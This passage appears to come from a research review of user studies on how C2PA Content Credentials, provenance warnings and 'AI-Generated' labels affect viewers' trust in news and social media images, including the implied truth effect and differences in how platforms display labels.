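About half of the participants saw warnings on some of the histories in their feeds. "Incomplete" meant someone had edited the file in a program that did not update the record, and "invalid" meant someone had tampered with the record. The researchers deliberately left these terms unexplained, as a real website might.

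| Mark on the post | Change in trust, truthful posts | Change in trust, misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary icon, no warnings anywhere in the feed | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.24 |
| Ordinary icon, warnings on other posts | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| "Incomplete" | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| "Invalid" | −1.14 | −0.68 |

An "invalid" mark therefore reduced trust in truthful posts more than the history reduced trust in deceptive composites. Feng and colleagues think participants confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. A deceptive composite can have a flawless record if every program logged its edits, and a real news photograph can have a broken one. Participants' comments support this reading. One liked "the color change that indicated there could be a problem with the image", although the colour referred to the record. Another wanted to replace "incomplete" with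 something like "unreliable source". A third took Adobe's name in the history to mean that someone had manipulated the picture. Viewers could make the same mistake about a picture that had only been cropped in EditorSuite.

It may be reasonable, though, for viewers to trust a picture less after a tampering warning. The "incomplete" mark is better evidence of confusion, because it lowered trust in a truthful news article by 0.48 points compared with the same article under an ordinary icon. It made no detectable difference on a deceptive composite, perhaps because the history already revealed the compositing. This comparison rests on one news article and one national image for each country.

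The opposite mistake is to take a sound provenance record as proof that the content is true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review, also raises this risk. Feng and colleagues found only a hint of it. Viewers trusted posts with an ordinary icon 0.08 points more when other posts in the feed had warnings, perhaps because they took a clean record as a sign of quality.

The experiment had no group that rated the posts twice without seeing any provenance, so some of the change between rounds could come from taking a second look or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. These effects can't explain the gap between the "incomplete" and ordinary versions of the news article, because both groups rated it twice. A bigger limitation is that the researchers showed everyone a picture guide to the interface before the second round, and the feed scrolled to each post automatically.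 A couple of participants said they would otherwise have missed the icon. Both composites each participant saw were deceptive, so the study doesn't show whether a harmless composite, such as a photograph with a logo added, would also lose trust.

The team also varied the icon's design and tried four names, including "Content Credentials" and "Content History". Neither choice made a significant difference to trust, agreement with the claims or self-rated understanding. Participants rated their understanding at 4.11 out of 5 on average, but their comments showed confusion. Several asked for traffic-light colours. Feng and colleagues suggest that early products might drop colour until people can tell a problem with the record from a problem with the picture. C2PA, by contrast, currently suggests a yellow or red badge.

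### Does more detail raise trust?

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, a 2026 conference paper by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, reports a much larger survey experiment, which looked at news sites rather than social media. The 6,114 participants, from the US, UK and Norway, each saw three article previews from a highly trusted brand in their own country and three from a less trusted one. The brands were CBS News and HuffPost in the US, BBC News and The Sun in the UK, and NRK and ABC Nyheter in Norway.

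Each picture had either nothing beneath it, a Content Credentials logo, a short set of source details, or a full panel. The short version gave facts such as the photographer, date and place. The full panel added a description of any edits and a statement about how the newsroom had verified the picture. The table gives the gains over no label, in points on seven-point scales.

| Display | Trust in the news brand | Credibility of the images | Clarity about the image's origin and edits |
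|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

Provenance information made people feel much better informed but changed their trust in the brand only modestly. The amount of provenance shown explained about 2% of the variation within each person's trust ratings. A logo alone did little, and in the US it didn't raise trust at all. Less trusted brands gained slightly more trust than trusted ones, by about 0.05 points for each extra step of detail. People who already used a brand gained slightly more confidence in its images than people who didn't. The researchers found no sign that the effect on trust depended on age, gender or political views.

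The full panel's advantage is hard to interpret because the panel includes a newsroom's statement that it verified the picture, and that editorial promise could raise trust without any signed record. The researchers also used only stock and editorial pictures, with no AI-generated ones, and didn't test the panel on deceptive images. Their results can show that the panel raises trust, but not that it helps people decide which pictures deserve trust. For example, a reader may think better of The Sun after seeing who took a stock photograph, even though the photographer's name reveals very little about the paper's reporting.

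Trattner and colleagues acknowledge that their prominent labels probably made the effects look larger than they would be on a live site. Participants didn't have to click on anything, and most articles covered neutral financial topics. The Research Council of Norway funded the study along with Project Reynir, a Norwegian programme whose goal is for 80% of the country's media industry to adopt C2PA's standard.

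The BBC's research gave less support for long panels. *Media Provenance*, a paper by Bevan, Earnshaw and other BBC and Norwegian staff, describes a survey of 200 people and interviews with 15. In the survey, 76% preferred a medium amount of information, and 89% agreed that the information was useful. The effect on trust was mainly neutral, though trust increased among people who did not use the BBC. Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*, an account of a talk by two BBC researchers, describes the medium level as a "tipping point" beyond which trust rose little.

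Trattner and colleagues found instead that trust kept rising up to the full panel. The two findings may be compatible, since people can prefer a short panel even if a long one raises their trust more. The BBC study had only 200 participants, so it could also have missed differences this small. A newspaper could follow readers' preferences by showing a short summary with more detail a click away, but many readers would then never see the details that produced the largest gains in trust.

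One BBC result shows how much trust can depend on things other than provenance. Without provenance information, people trusted pictures taken by members of the public most, stock pictures less and the BBC's editorial pictures least. With it, they trusted all three about equally.

The BBC later ran a separate live trial on its news website, in which BBC Verify, its fact-checking team, attached signed notes to pictures and videos from the public. It collected feedback from readers who interacted with the provenance panel. Trattner and colleagues cite BBC figures, apparently from this trial, showing that 83% of participants reported more trust and 96% found the credentials useful. Readers who open a provenance panel and answer a question about it are likely to be unusually interested in provenance, so these percentages are weak evidence of how the wider audience would respond.

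There is much less evidence on audio. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the fake parts of 20 speech recordings. Some participants saw a text label saying the recording came from a trusted source, regardless of what it contained. The label had no overall effect on accuracy, but people who saw it spent an average of about half a minute less on each recording. They may have listened less carefully, but the sample is too small to be confident of that, and a plain text label is not a C2PA display.

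### Noticing the icon and understanding it

Project Reynir and the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 ran a test closer to ordinary reading. Media Cluster Norway's *Increasing Trust With Media Provenance In Newsrooms* (2025) reports the results from 2,032 respondents and six interviews. The test used the project's own icon, which was shaped like C2PA's pin but had an "i" instead of "cr".

Sixty per cent of respondents did not notice the icon, and 28% specifically identified it. Media Cluster Norway, which manages the project, considers this close to a good balance between visibility and distraction. That view is generous given that most people missed the icon, especially if a publisher wants to use it to disclose something important.

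When asked what the "i" icon meant, 79% of respondents chose "I can get more information about the content". Only 9% thought it meant fact-checking, and 5% thought it meant that someone had verified the content as authentic. This is a good result for the "i", which is meant to show that more information is available. When asked to choose between several icons, 64% preferred the "i" and 3% preferred the "Cr" icon. The comparison wasn't fair, because respondents had already spent the test looking at the "i", but 3% is still a poor result for C2PA's own symbol. Most respondents also wanted the icon on top of the picture, a placement C2PA now advises against.

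The details behind the icon got a more worrying response, as 81% of respondents thought this information made it easier to tell real from fake. That is partly reasonable, because a date can expose an old picture presented as new, and interviewees wanted dates for this reason. They discussed, for example, a photograph of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, which would mean something different if it had been taken before the two men fell out.

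But the 81% figure measures only confidence, since the report describes no test of whether people could tell real pictures from fake ones. The prototype panel also included statements that nobody had edited the picture and that TV 2 had verified it under its code of ethics. Respondents who believed TV 2 might reasonably have felt helped by these assurances rather than by the signature. One interviewee said it was important "to know that images are real", but a provenance record cannot guarantee that. The most likely explanation is that people understood the icon correctly but inferred too much from the panel.

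Another Norwegian study, *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System* (Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, 2025), found the same kind of overreach. The researchers showed 202 people in the US and UK real news articles under invented newspaper names. One group saw no labels, one saw a simplified C2PA label, and two saw a letter grade for the image, one in colour and one in black and white. The Research Council of Norway funded the work.

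The labels described only the images, but all of them raised trust in the articles and none significantly raised trust in the images. When asked what the label meant, 44% of those who had seen one included the trustworthiness of the article in their answers. That figure probably understates the confusion, because Forstner and colleagues counted "how much of the picture is real/fake" as a correct answer, although C2PA says Content Credentials do not show this.

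Participants found the letter grades easier to understand than the C2PA label. This is unsurprising, since a grade gives viewers a judgment that C2PA leaves them to make themselves. Only 2% to 6% of participants in each group clicked for an explanation of the label, so a site can't rely on a help page to correct misunderstandings.

### What a missing label suggests

Labelling some content can also make people believe unlabelled content more, which is called the implied truth effect. Researchers first described it for fact-checking warnings, where readers seemed to assume that a story without a warning had passed a check.

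Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether AI labels have a similar effect. In April 2025 the team, from several German research institutions, surveyed 1,354 people in the US and EU. Everyone judged the same 24 social media posts, divided equally between four types:

- A true claim with a real photograph.
- A false claim with a real photograph, such as a post about an unknown species in Chernobyl.
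- A true claim with an AI-generated image, such as a post about Lady Gaga appearing in a television series.
- A false claim with an AI-generated image, such as a post about a mob storming a hospital in Birmingham.

A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. A third group saw the same label, but one in three posts was mislabelled.

As lawmakers hope, the labels helped people reject false posts with AI images, but only slightly. People correctly rejected 84.9% of these posts when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. However, people in the groups with labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of the claim, much as participants in Feng and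 colleagues' study treated a warning about the provenance record as a judgment of the picture.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest two explanations for the increased belief in false claims shown with real photographs: the implied truth effect, or the labels drawing attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as a misleading caption on a genuine picture. The experiment can't separate the two. The team also notes that Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of AI labels on text headlines found no such spillover. The survey told participants to look for false claims, which most people don't do when scrolling through a feed, and the labels were much blunter than a C2PA summary. Still, 75.7% of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms, so public demand is a poor guide to whether labels improve judgement.

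AI labels can lead viewers to trust unlabelled photographs too much, whereas C2PA's July 2026 advice to be cautious about files without Content Credentials can lead them to trust those photographs too little. The advice makes most sense for a picture presented as coming from a newspaper known to sign everything it publishes.

Differences between platforms make a missing label even harder to interpret. In February 2026, Young and colleagues created an AI image with Content Credentials and shared it on several sites. LinkedIn displayed the "Cr" icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the user opted in to one.

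The camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phones attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG photograph it takes, not just to those involving AI. Google gives the implied truth effect as a reason. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, write that when only synthetic content has labels, people wrongly assume that everything else is "not AI". Google wants people to divide media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it.

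Sorting pictures by whether they have credentials is better than labelling only AI images, because a real photograph can then carry evidence of its origin. But it puts a genuine picture from an older phone in the same group as an anonymous fake, since neither has credentials. Google Photos shows credentials in an "About" panel, so people who don't open the panel can't tell which group a picture is in.

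*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) also suggests that labelling both human and AI content could make unlabelled content less ambiguous. In that experiment, people saw each face for four seconds with a label giving its origin as human or AI, and had no reliable way to reject a wrong label. Labelling everything would therefore make false labels more harmful. A "camera" label on an AI-generated picture, such as the one Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign, could mislead viewers more than no label at all.
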